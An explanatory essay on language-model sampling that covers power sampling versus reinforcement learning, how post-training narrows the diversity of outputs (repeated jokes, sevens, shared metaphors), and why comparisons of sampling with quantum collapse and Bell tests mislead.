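Suppose the current text is "Rain on the roof" (0.20) and plain sampling proposes "Moon over water" (0.36). The ratio of their fourth powers is 1.8⁴, or 10.5. Plain sampling proposes the Moon poem 1.8 times as often as the Rain poem, so the algorithm divides by 1.8 to correct for this and gets 5.8. Because the result is above 1, it accepts the change. It would accept the reverse change with probability 1/5.8, or 0.17. Over a long run, the share of each poem approaches its sharpened probability.

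Karan and Du compared this with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, which they used to train the same models on maths problems with checkable answers. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues later published a faster version of the sampling method in *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026). The table shows the percentage accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition maths (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

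| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Temperature 0.25, each token | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling, Karan and Du | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Power sampling, Ji and colleagues | 75.8 | 60.4 | 40.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on maths | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

With sharpened sampling, a model can nearly match its own reinforcement-trained version without further training. But ordinary low temperature accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that the original method gained on MATH500. Sharpening whole texts instead of tokens added the other 5.8 points and required generating nearly nine times as many tokens as standard sampling.

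The gains were smaller in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), where power sampling added 2.35 to 3.50 points over standard sampling on MATH500 for three base models. It gave no consistent gain on AIME, a harder maths competition. With Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2025 AIME problems, it scored 13.75 per cent, compared with 13.33 for greedy decoding. Reinforcement learning stayed roughly 5 to 14 points ahead.

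### The sum over sharpened futures

To sample from p(text)^α one token at a time, a decoder would need weights like those for "Rain" and "Moon" in the previous section. In general, the weight of a candidate token v is

p(v | text so far)^α × ζ(v)

where ζ(v) is the sum, over every possible completion after v, of that completion's probability raised to the power α. Token-level temperature uses the first factor and leaves out ζ.

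Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has to work out 2 + 2. It starts with PLAN (probability 0.4) or GUESS (0.6). After PLAN it answers 4 with probability 0.95, after GUESS with probability 0.55, and otherwise it answers 5. With α = 4:

| First token | Own probability⁴ | ζ | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLAN | 0.0256 | 0.95⁴ + 0.05⁴ = 0.815 | 0.0209 | 0.55 |
| GUESS | 0.1296 | 0.55⁴ + 0.45⁴ = 0.133 | 0.0172 | 0.45 |

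Without ζ, PLAN's share would be only 0.165. In this example, plain sampling gives the right answer 71 per cent of the time, token-level temperature 74 per cent, and exact sharpening 86 per cent.

ζ measures how concentrated the probability of future text is, although Ji and colleagues describe it as capturing the quality of that text. If GUESS led to the wrong answer, 5, with probability 0.95, its ζ would be as high as PLAN's. Plain sampling would then be right 41 per cent of the time and exact sharpening only 16 per cent. Looking ahead helps only if the model's confident continuations tend to be correct.

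For real models, Ji and colleagues estimate ζ by generating eight continuations from each of the eight most probable candidates at a step and averaging the continuations' probabilities, each raised to the power α − 1. They also correct a bias caused by dividing one noisy estimate by another. In the case where the original algorithm was slowest, their method cut the time per question from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 minutes.

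As described in the first section, Blondel and colleagues use a term that pools the scores of all possible continuations. That term equals log ζ if the score of a whole text is α × log p(text). So there is an ordinary next-token model that would produce perfectly sharpened texts by plain sampling, with no search or rewriting.

That model is hard to find. Blondel and colleagues show that the number of steps in the explicit conversion grows exponentially with text length, while the number in the reverse conversion grows only in proportion to it. Training can avoid the explicit calculation by adjusting a network until its next-token scores approximate the right ones, but their guarantee weakens as texts get longer. The KL divergence between the two distributions over whole texts is at most twice the maximum length times the largest error in any next-token score. With an error of 0.01 and a limit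 of 500 tokens, the divergence could be as high as 10, so the bound guarantees very little.

If reinforcement learning rewards good texts and penalises drifting from the original model, with a weight of one on the penalty, the ideal result is the original distribution with each text's probability multiplied by e^reward, then rescaled. When the reward is (α − 1) × log p(text), the multiplication gives p(text)^α. Power sampling therefore targets the distribution that reinforcement learning would ideally produce if it rewarded text that was already probable under the original model. GRPO's reward in these experiments is for correct answers, so its target matches power sampling's only to the extent that probable answers are correct.

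### Samplers that miss their target

Karan and Du reported that power sampling made solutions longer, averaging 679 tokens against 600 for the base model. This is odd, because raising probabilities to the fourth power should favour short texts even more.

In the translation example, suppose there are 1.25 million good translations, each 40 tokens long, and they again share a total probability of 0.8. The empty string still has a probability of 0.001, so plain sampling still produces it once in 1,000 attempts. After raising every probability to the fourth power, the empty string outweighs all 1.25 million translations combined by nearly five million to one.

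In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue that existing samplers avoid this collapse because they never get close to p(text)^α. In the propose-and-accept method, the difference in probability between two long texts far outweighs the correction for how the model proposed them, so the algorithm accepts almost any text more probable than the current one and rejects the rest. In the faster method, one very probable continuation dominates each average. A third method, Power-SMC, advances many partial texts in parallel and copies the promising ones. In a run with 64 partial texts, the final texts shared only six distinct beginnings.

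Talwar and colleagues tested whether the mathematics of the power distribution mattered by trying a much cruder search. It generated 16 texts at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and replaced the rest with copies of them. With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, this search scored 70.0 per cent on MATH500, compared with 70.6 for Power-SMC and 63.1 for low temperature alone. Most of the benefit evidently came from picking probable texts out of a set of plausible ones.

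They then fine-tuned models to produce p(text)^α directly, so that the network learned the lookahead term. The fine-tuned models came much closer to the target distribution than the samplers had. But the base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short answers, and they could not report a score for it. As with translation in 2019, the approximate methods had worked partly because they did not reach their target.

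### When probability tracks correctness

Zenn and Geiping tested the underlying assumption on Qwen and Olmo models, using eight decoding methods and six benchmarks. The results depended heavily on which texts they compared.

Among answers to different questions in the same benchmark, the more probable ones were usually more likely to be correct. The relationship was strongest on MATH500 and negative for base models on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as formatting rules. A positive correlation could arise simply because easy questions get answers that are both probable and correct. In that case, probability would help someone decide which answers to trust but wouldn't help a decoder choose between two answers to the same question.

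The relevant comparison for that choice is between repeated answers to the same question. Zenn and Geiping drew 32 answers per question at a low temperature and found correlations scattered evenly around zero. The average correlation was positive only on MATH500. Weighting each answer's vote by its probability usually did worse than counting all answers equally.

Changing the decoder did not reliably improve accuracy either. Stronger settings of a method almost always produced more probable text, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. No method consistently beat a token-level temperature of 0.25 across the benchmarks, even when the researchers picked each method's best setting after seeing the results.

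Probability was a better guide to correctness where models were already accurate. Across benchmarks and models, accuracy correlated with the strength of this relationship at 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. Among repeated answers to the same question, probability also tended to be more strongly linked to correctness when the model usually got that question right.

### Length, task and training

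An identity in Zenn and Geiping's paper helps explain why sharpening can ruin translations and improve maths. As α rises, the average of any property of the text changes at a rate equal to the covariance between that property and the text's log probability. (Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together.) Sharpening therefore makes answers to a question more accurate if the correct ones tend to be more probable, and shorter if the short ones do. Both can happen at once, and the sign of either covariance can change as α grows.

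Length matters less in the successful reasoning experiments because the samplers choose among texts that the model has written at low temperature, and most of these are unfinished and equally long. An empty answer would be chosen over many of these texts, but the model almost never proposes one, whereas exact search considers it immediately. The fixed-length translation results fit this explanation, since the most probable text was good once the length was right.

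The task also matters. Competition maths is the best case found so far, and the repeated-answer correlations suggest that its results shouldn't be generalised to science questions or programming. In open-ended writing, GPT-2's most probable texts were poor even at a fixed length, because repeating a passage is very predictable. The degree of sharpening matters too. Only the mode remains as α goes to infinity, but Ji and colleagues got their best results with α at 4 or 5 and worse ones at 8.

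Training can change which texts are probable. On IFEval, the negative correlation in base models became slightly positive in post-trained ones. Talwar and colleagues suggest that training on chat also gives a model a stronger prior over answer length. The instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B did not collapse under their fine-tuning. It scored 78.4 per cent on MATH500 and 41.0 per cent on GPQA, the best results of any method they tried on that model. Phi-3.5-mini, a weaker instruction-trained model, scored 43.6 per cent on MATH500 after the same procedure, below the 46.6 per cent it scored with the sampler that missed its target.

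## Asking for the same thing many times: how post-training narrows the spread

Power sampling sharpens a model's distribution over whole texts while the model writes. Post-training can sharpen it beforehand, and you can see the result by making the same request many times. *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023) collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT, and 909 of them were identical to one of 25 jokes. The four most common jokes appeared more than a hundred times each, and none of the 25 was new.

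Repeated requests show the spread of a model's completions without widening it. A higher temperature changes the odds of each completion, but it is applied to the next-token probabilities that training produced. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, changes those probabilities before any decoding setting acts on them.

### A reward and a penalty

In one common form of post-training, people compare or rate answers, and developers train a second model to predict those judgments as a numerical reward. They then adjust the language model to maximise

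average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

The KL term measures how far the new distribution over whole completions has moved from the starting one, and β sets how heavily that movement counts. For a completion y with reward r(y), the ideal result is

p_new(y) = p_start(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z rescales all the completions at once. The previous section used the special case where β is 1.

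Suppose the starting model writes only two poems, one about the sea with probability 0.6 and one about a car park with probability 0.4. Raters give the sea poem a reward of 1 and the car park poem 0. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of the sea poem by e, or 2.72, which raises its probability to 0.80. With β at 0.5 the probability is 0.92, and with β at 0.1 it is 0.99997. Without any penalty, the ideal model would write the sea poem every time.

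If the raters like both poems equally, the formula leaves their probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4, whatever the value of β. So the reward and penalty alone narrow the spread only between texts that earn different rewards. This doesn't obviously explain the repeated jokes, because many coffee jokes are about equally good.

### Raters who like familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters break such ties in favour of familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what they have seen before and can process easily. As a measure of familiarity, the researchers used the log probability that a base model gives to a text. If raters add w times this quantity to a text's true merit, the ideal result becomes

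p_new(y) ∝ p_start(y)^(1 + w/β) × e^(merit(y)/β)

Among texts of equal merit, this raises the starting probabilities to a power greater than one. Power sampling is meant to sharpen the distribution over whole texts in the same way, but here the network has learned the sharpening, so plain sampling produces it. With w at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the power is 6, and the probabilities of two equally good poems go from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.92 and 0.08.

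To test whether w is positive, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of human ratings. Both answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful when it was more probable under a base model. The estimated w was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

That is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but weaker evidence that familiarity is why. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more probable. The estimates use log probability per token, but the formula uses the log probability of the whole text, so 0.57 can't go directly into the exponent.

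### Which stage narrows the most

Raters' preferences can't be the whole explanation, because much of the narrowing happens before developers train on them. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training comes next, often using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

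Zhang and colleagues studied poems written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at each of these stages. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) did the same with stories and different models.

| Task and measure | Base model | After fine-tuning on examples | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems: diversity score | 45.4% | 20.8% | 10.8% |
| Stories: branching factor | 4.05 | 2.35 | 2.17 |

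In both cases, imitating example answers removed more of the spread than preference training did, but this doesn't always hold. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the example stage cut the branching factor by 42.3 per cent and DPO cut it by 20.5 per cent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO cut it more (25.6 per cent, against 14.9). One plausible reason the example stage narrows the spread is that its data often show a single answer to each request. *PRISM* (2026) argues that in reasoning and code, training on one solution per problem misses many valid ones, and that supplying more solutions doesn't help if training still collapses them into one dominant pattern.

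### How many next steps remain

The branching factor in the table expresses entropy per token. If completions of N tokens have a total entropy of H bits, the branching factor is 2^(H/N), the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same average uncertainty. For texts of ten tokens, a branching factor of 2 corresponds to 1,024 equally likely texts, and a factor of 1.2 to about six.

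Yang and colleagues estimated the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, from 50 samples per prompt. They tested Llama models on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories. Post-training typically made the branching factor two to five times smaller. The drop was largest at the start of an answer, where the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2.

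With so few likely tokens left, decoding settings affect the output less. On science and maths questions, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 and removing truncation cut the Llama-3-70B base model's accuracy from 78.0 to 63.5 per cent, but the instruction-tuned version's only from 78.5 to 75.9 per cent. Tuning reduced the drop less in the smaller model, whose tuned version still fell from 63.0 to 50.5 per cent.

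The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer gets longer, in both base and tuned models, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then started falling again. So a model becomes more predictable as it conditions on its own writing, and post-training mainly lowers the branching factor at the start of the answer.

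Part of that lower level may come from the opening words alone. The researchers had a 70-billion-parameter base model write answers, but whenever its most probable token had a low probability, a small instruction-tuned model supplied one word instead. Most of these insertions came early, and they lowered the base model's branching factor. This suggests that the base model's distribution already contains narrow, assistant-like continuations, and that post-training makes the openings that lead to them much more probable. The experiment doesn't rule out other changes later in the text.

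Opening words can also move a tuned model away from its usual answer. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku many times for a love story about a nurse, and the typical story had a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening made the nurse male, the stories included more same-sex couples. But after the words "nurse and his partner", Claude sometimes still made the nurse a woman.

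### Sevens, scissors and coffee

Random numbers make a cleaner test than jokes because the right distribution is known. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. They compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions of it, at 8 and 70 billion parameters.

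The base models came fairly close to giving each number equally often. The post-trained versions gave 7 far more often than any other number, and Meta's own instruction-tuned version gave it most of the time. By a standard measure, the post-trained models were at least about ten times as far from the uniform distribution as the base models.

The base models also answered 7 most often, though by a much smaller margin. Sharpening would produce this pattern. In an invented example, a base model gives 7 a probability of 0.12 and each of the other ten numbers 0.088. Raising these probabilities to the tenth power and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 7 a probability of 0.69.

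Predictability is a disadvantage in games. West and Potts had the models play rock paper scissors against a program that could see their next-move probabilities and always countered the most likely move. A perfectly random player would break even. Per hundred rounds, the 70-billion-parameter base model lost 15 more than it won, and Meta's tuned version lost 50 more than it won. The tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people often do.

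The third test was a set of poetry contests in which three large models each wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics. People judged the poems separately for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic but never the most pleasant one. One of its coffee poems opens with "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", while a poem by a tuned version opens with "Rich aroma fills the air". Overall preference correlated with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). The study is small, with only four topics, but its results fit the idea that training on people's preferences favours the expected poem.

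### "Time is a river"

Different companies' models also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 100 open-ended requests based on what people had asked chatbots, and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, using a temperature of 1.0 and nucleus sampling at 0.9. To compare the answers, they used a separate model to turn each one into a vector and measured the similarity of the vectors, where 1 means the same direction.

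When one of the 25 models reported in detail answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity among its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began an advertisement for phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

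Jiang and colleagues note for scale that answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object that this comparison makes 0.8 look more remarkable than it is, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They therefore measured pairs of answers that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of about 0.7. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

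Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Of 750 answers, 80.5 per cent compared time to a river, as did 90.2 per cent of answers from 43 of the original study's models. Time was among the least varied of twelve topics, but the newer models' average similarity across all twelve was 0.805, in line with the original result, so newer models still repeat themselves a good deal.

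These results don't show that post-training is responsible, because neither study compares models before and after it. They also lack a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a hundred people might well do the same. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, lowered the most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

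### Text that is easier to foresee

A narrower distribution should also make future text easier to predict from a model's hidden states. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version, which was trained on human preferences. They used linear probes on a late layer to predict tokens up to three places beyond the next one. The probes were more accurate when the chat model read its own text than when the base model read its own.

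In a control by Li and colleagues, the base model's hidden states predicted the chat model's future tokens better than the chat model's hidden states predicted the base model's. So the chat model's text is easier to predict, even for a model that didn't write it. This could explain the higher accuracy more simply than Li and colleagues' description of it as thinking ahead, and it wouldn't require post-training to have added any planning.

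Li and colleagues also sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, adjusting truncation so that the base and chat models had similar variety in short phrases. Even so, the most common ten-word stretch appeared in about 60 per cent of the chat model's answers to a prompt, almost twice the base model's figure. Different answers often contained the same long phrases in the same order, with varied wording in between. The researchers call these phrases anchor spans and compare them to an outline. Much of what varies between samples is therefore detail around a fixed structure, but comparing finished texts can't establish whether the model represents the outline before writing it.

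### The right frequencies from a predictable process

A model that outputs 7 nearly every time can still write a varied list. When West and Potts asked for ten random numbers in a single reply, the overall frequencies became more even for all the post-trained models, and some of the large ones came closer to uniform than the base model. This was partly because they avoided repeats. Ten random draws from 11 numbers most often include three repeats, as did the base models' lists, while the post-trained models' lists most often included none.

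Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Models and E-Models*, studied this gap at the level of single tokens. They gave eight models a target distribution, such as 70 per cent for the number 2 and 10 per cent each for 1, 3 and 4, and asked each one for a list of several hundred numbers that followed it. They then compared the target with the next-token probabilities at each step and with the frequencies in the finished list.

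Four of the models, including Mistral Small and GPT-4o, assigned next-token probabilities fairly close to the target. Gu and colleagues call these exploratory models, or E-models. The other four, including Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, are called deterministic models, or D-models. They assigned almost all the probability to a single number at each step, and which number it was changed from step to step. The table shows the average gap per number between the target and each measure.

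| Target | Models | Gap at each step | Gap in the finished list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number at 70% | D-models | 0.179 | 0.113 |
| One number at 70% | E-models | 0.101 | 0.082 |
| Nearly even | D-models | 0.173 | 0.024 |
| Nearly even | E-models | 0.095 | 0.031 |

For the nearly even target, the D-models' lists were slightly more accurate than the E-models', although the D-models' probabilities at individual steps were much less accurate. A list with the right frequencies is therefore weak evidence that a model has the right probabilities at any step. Someone who asks a D-model for one number in each of a hundred new conversations sees only the first step each time, so they may get the same number in nearly all of them. Llama 3.1's frequent sevens fit that pattern.

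Gu and colleagues checked whether the D-models made a number more probable when the list had too few of it. The correlation was below 0.1. They suggest that the models may instead follow a plan for the whole list, but they didn't test this. A model could also get the frequencies right by repeating a fixed pattern of ten numbers, such as 2, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3, 2, 2, 4, without tracking counts or planning the whole list.

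### Asking for the probabilities

A user can also ask a model to describe a distribution. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the sum of two dice to compare the probabilities a model gives when asked with those read from its next-token predictions. As the title states, the two don't match.

Zhang and colleagues used this gap in Verbalized Sampling, a method that involves asking the model for several answers at once, each with a probability, instead of one. Three separate direct requests for a story starting with "Without a goodbye" all produced stories about a woman named Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, the stories were about an email from an old friend, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapsed during a dance.

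The method increased the diversity of creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, measured by the similarity of text vectors. On the post-trained Llama model in the table of training stages, it kept about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, compared with about a quarter for direct requests. Human raters also saw more variety, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
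|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| A list of answers | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| A list with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For jokes, almost all of the gain came from asking for a list. If a model tells one joke 90 per cent of the time, even its most probable list of five different jokes contains four others. Asking for probabilities as well added more for poems and stories, but it seems to add little when a question has many short, correct answers. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), 100 answers from Llama 8B covered 92.4 per cent of the possibilities with a plain request for many answers and 93.8 per cent with Verbalized Sampling. For GPT-4o, Verbalized Sampling covered less than the plain request, at 87.2 per cent compared with 92.8.

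The stated probabilities can still be informative. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities and averaged the figures over ten trials. The averages were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text used for pretraining, with a KL divergence of 0.12. When asked directly for a state, the model kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas.

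So Claude could describe a broad distribution that it didn't sample from. Its figures matched frequencies in a body of text rather than those of its own answers, and the figures were themselves sampled as part of a completion. A joke labelled 0.08 might not come up in 8 per cent of single requests.

### An answer to a different question

Whether the narrowing is a fault depends on what the probabilities are meant to describe. Wagner and Abend distinguish three distributions that people often treat as one. The completion distribution describes what people would write next, the response distribution what an assistant should answer, and the event distribution what happens in the world.

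If a coin lands on heads 70 per cent of the time, the best way to predict each toss is to always say heads, which is right 70 per cent of the time. Saying heads at random on 70 per cent of tosses is right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). An ideal assistant asked to predict a toss would therefore answer "heads" with probability 1, even if it knew the coin's bias exactly. A user can learn the bias by asking for it as a number.

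The same applies to language. After "The keys to the cabinet", a base model should divide its probability between "are" and "is" according to how often people write each. An assistant asked which word is most likely to come next should answer "are" every time. Wagner and Abend argue that researchers who expect the probabilities and the answers to match, and count the difference as an error, misinterpret their measurements. They also point out that if a model answered questions about the shape of the Earth in proportion to public opinion, some users would get a confident answer that it is flat.

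This is a strong defence of narrow answers to factual questions, and it explains why an assistant's probabilities are a poor guide to its base model's. It is weaker for creative requests. Wagner and Abend class story writing as a task for the completion distribution, where the aim is to continue a story in original ways. The most popular joke may be the best answer for a user who wants only one, but a user who asks a hundred times, or compares answers with other users, will mind the repetition. And when a user asks for a random number from 0 to 10, the ideal response distribution is itself uniform, so an assistant that nearly always says 7 is answering poorly.

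## Sampling described as quantum collapse

A user who regenerates a chatbot's reply can get a different text from the same prompt, and the model gave both texts some probability before either appeared. People often describe this in terms from quantum physics, saying that the possible texts are in superposition and that sampling collapses them to one.

In quantum physics, a superposition combines several possible states of a particle, such as two positions. Each state has an amplitude, a number that can be positive, negative or complex, and the square of its size is the probability of finding the particle in that state. A measurement finds only one state. On the traditional view, the measurement collapses the superposition and the other possibilities disappear. On the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, nothing collapses and every outcome happens in its own branch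 of a multiverse.

### From multiverse to collapse

The comparison between sampling and quantum mechanics began with Everett's many-worlds interpretation. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, called models such as GPT-3 "multiverse generators". Sampling several times from one prompt gives several continuations, and software can keep and extend them all, producing a branching tree of stories. Reynolds and McDonell call the link to Everett an analogy, but they claim literally that anyone who runs the model can explore such a tree, and they built a writing tool to do this. When GPT-3 gave one token more than 99 per cent of the probability, forcing a second branch there led to incoherent text. One of their methods therefore branched only where several tokens were likely. It produced long unbranched stretches separated by forks, much like the forking tokens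 that later resampling studies found.

They also distinguished uncertainty about what will happen next in a story from uncertainty about what is already true, such as whether a mysterious mentor is good or evil. The mentor will turn out to be good in some continuations of the same text and evil in others.

In 2022, a writer using the pseudonym Janus described a language model as a simulator and the characters in its text as simulacra. The model is like the laws of physics, which govern people and rocks but are neither. Shanahan and colleagues, who credit Janus, combined these ideas a year later. In their account, a chatbot maintains a superposition of simulacra, which they define as a distribution over possible characters, rather than playing one fixed character. Sampling collapses the possible next tokens to one, and the possible continuations form a multiverse. This mixes rival interpretations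 of quantum physics, since the many-worlds interpretation has no collapse, but the mixture is harmless because the terms stand only for a distribution and a draw from it. Shanahan and colleagues also say they don't mean to imply that a chatbot explicitly represents its possible characters, so they claim only that the distribution is defined, not that the model encodes it.

*Production of simulacra*, a short archived note, makes the most explicit comparison between sampling and quantum collapse. It first describes the generation loop in plain terms, then interprets the model's rule as moving the text forward in time and each draw as a measurement. Proponents of "semiotic physics", an attempt to study generated text as a physicist studies a moving system, make the same comparison, but their formal definitions require next-token probabilities to obey the ordinary axioms of probability. None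 of these writers claims that a language model is a quantum system.

### Cancelling, copying and looking

Sampling resembles quantum collapse in some ways, but so does dealing from a shuffled deck of cards. Many texts are possible before generation, only one is produced, and each sampled token changes the odds of later ones. Likewise, any of 52 cards can come first, only one does, and drawing an ace makes a second ace less likely.

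Interference sets quantum physics apart from card games. Suppose a particle can reach a detector by two routes, with amplitudes of 1/2 and −1/2. If only one route is open, the particle arrives a quarter of the time. If both are open, the amplitudes cancel and it never arrives. Completions can't cancel this way. The probability that a poem will contain the word "water" is the sum of the probabilities of all the poems that contain it, and none of these is negative. Features inside the network do suppress one another while it computes a next-token distribution, but the result is a list of ordinary probabilities.

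A conversation with a chatbot also differs from a quantum state in that it can always be copied. Physicists have proved that no device can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state, but a conversation is just text, so software can run the next step a thousand times and return to any earlier point. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) uses the image of a multiverse of conversations, but adds that a user can rewind and rerun a conversation without destroying the branches already visited.

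Software can also read a language model's distribution without disturbing it, because the model outputs every next-token probability before each draw. Measuring one particle, by contrast, gives a single outcome and never reveals the amplitudes.

### A random number from outside

In *Heads or Tails*, Simmons (2025) treats the draw, which happens outside the network, as a deterministic function of the next-token distribution and a random number between 0 and 1. For the five poems, the software could write "Rain" if the first number is below 0.6 and "Moon" otherwise. After "Moon", it could write "over" if the second number is below 0.9 and "under" otherwise. The numbers 0.72 and 0.35 then always produce "Moon over water", and changing 0.35 to 0.95 produces "Moon under ice".

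Software usually gets these numbers from a pseudo-random generator, a formula that turns a starting value, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed gives the same sequence, and therefore the same text if the model, prompt and settings are also the same. In practice the text can still differ, because rounding differences between runs can shift a probability slightly, and a random number close to a boundary may then select a different token.

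A fixed seed determines the whole poem before the first word appears. But the seed isn't an input to the network, so nobody could read the outcome from the hidden states at that point. Simmons describes coin tosses similarly. The way a coin leaves the hand determines how it lands, and people call the result random because they can't tell which tosses will give heads. For a language model, the hidden cause of each outcome is a number that a programmer can print.

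If a device that measures photons replaced the random number generator, a real quantum event would select each token, but it would happen in the device, and the network would do the same calculations. A decoder can also remove chance altogether, as greedy decoding does. Simmons imagines a model that simulates a coin by giving "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49. Sampling from these probabilities would simulate a nearly fair coin, while greedy decoding would answer "Heads" every time.

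### How much each token settles

Sampling a token usually settles only part of a text, whereas "collapse" suggests a single event that reduces all the possibilities to one. For the five poems, the entropy falls from 2.11 bits to 1.58 if the first word is "Rain", or to 0.47 if it is "Moon", and the poem is not determined until the second word.

On average, sampling a token never increases the entropy of the whole completion, but an unlikely token can increase it. Suppose a chatbot starts its reply with "Yes" 99 per cent of the time and then always writes the same sentence. The other 1 per cent of the time, it starts with "But", followed by one of 1,024 equally likely sentences. The entropy is 0.18 bits before the first word and 10 bits after "But".

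Sampling narrows the possible completions gradually, token by token, and not in one sudden collapse as the popular image suggests. The quantum comparison can still hold, because physicists can also measure one of several entangled particles and leave the others partly undetermined.

Conditional probability describes the same process without any physics. Sampling "Moon" raises the probability of "Moon over water" from 0.36 to 0.90, just as turning over a card changes the odds in a card game. This account gives exact numbers and covers everything the collapse comparison gets right.

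Talk of updating can suggest that the answer is already fixed but hidden, which is wrong for a chatbot that has only agreed to think of an object. The quantum vocabulary avoids this mistake, but so does saying that the answer is "not drawn yet".

### Horses, tigers and Bell's inequality

Some researchers make the stronger claim that the answers of language models have statistics that classical probability can't explain. Their main evidence is a test from physics. In 1964, John Bell derived a limit on how strongly measurements of separated particles can agree if each result depends only on local conditions and on information the particles already share. Experiments have found agreement above that limit.

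The usual version of the test is the CHSH inequality. Two people each answer one of two questions, and every answer counts as +1 or −1. For each of the four combinations of questions, the experimenter multiplies the two answers and averages the products over many trials. Adding three of these averages and subtracting the fourth gives a number called S. If neither person's answer depends on which question the other gets, S must lie between −2 and 2. Quantum particles can reach about 2.83, and the arithmetic maximum is 4.

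Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2025) adapted this to ChatGPT and Gemini in *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language*. Each time, they asked for a good example of "The Animal Acts" and offered two animals and two sounds. The table shows ChatGPT's averages over 81 repetitions with a prompt that encouraged imaginative answers.

| Animals | Sounds | Counted as +1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
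| Horse, bear | Growls, whinnies | Horse growls, bear whinnies | −0.802 |
| Horse, bear | Snorts, meows | Horse snorts, bear meows | 0.284 |
| Tiger, cat | Growls, whinnies | Tiger growls, cat whinnies | 0.235 |
| Tiger, cat | Snorts, meows | Tiger snorts, cat meows | 0.926 |

Subtracting the first average from the sum of the others gives 2.25. With a more neutral prompt, ChatGPT scored 3.09. Gemini scored 2.12 and 4 with the same two prompts. Aerts and colleagues had earlier found 2.42 in a study of 81 people, and they conclude that human and artificial cognition share a quantum-like structure.

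The scores have a simpler explanation. The model reads the animals and the sounds together, so its choice of animal can depend on which sounds are available. ChatGPT chose the cat 38 per cent of the time when the sounds were growls and whinnies, but 85 per cent when one of them was meows. This dependence breaks the assumption behind the limit of 2. A fixed list of four sensible answers (the horse whinnies, the horse snorts, the tiger growls, the cat meows) scores 4, which no quantum system can reach.

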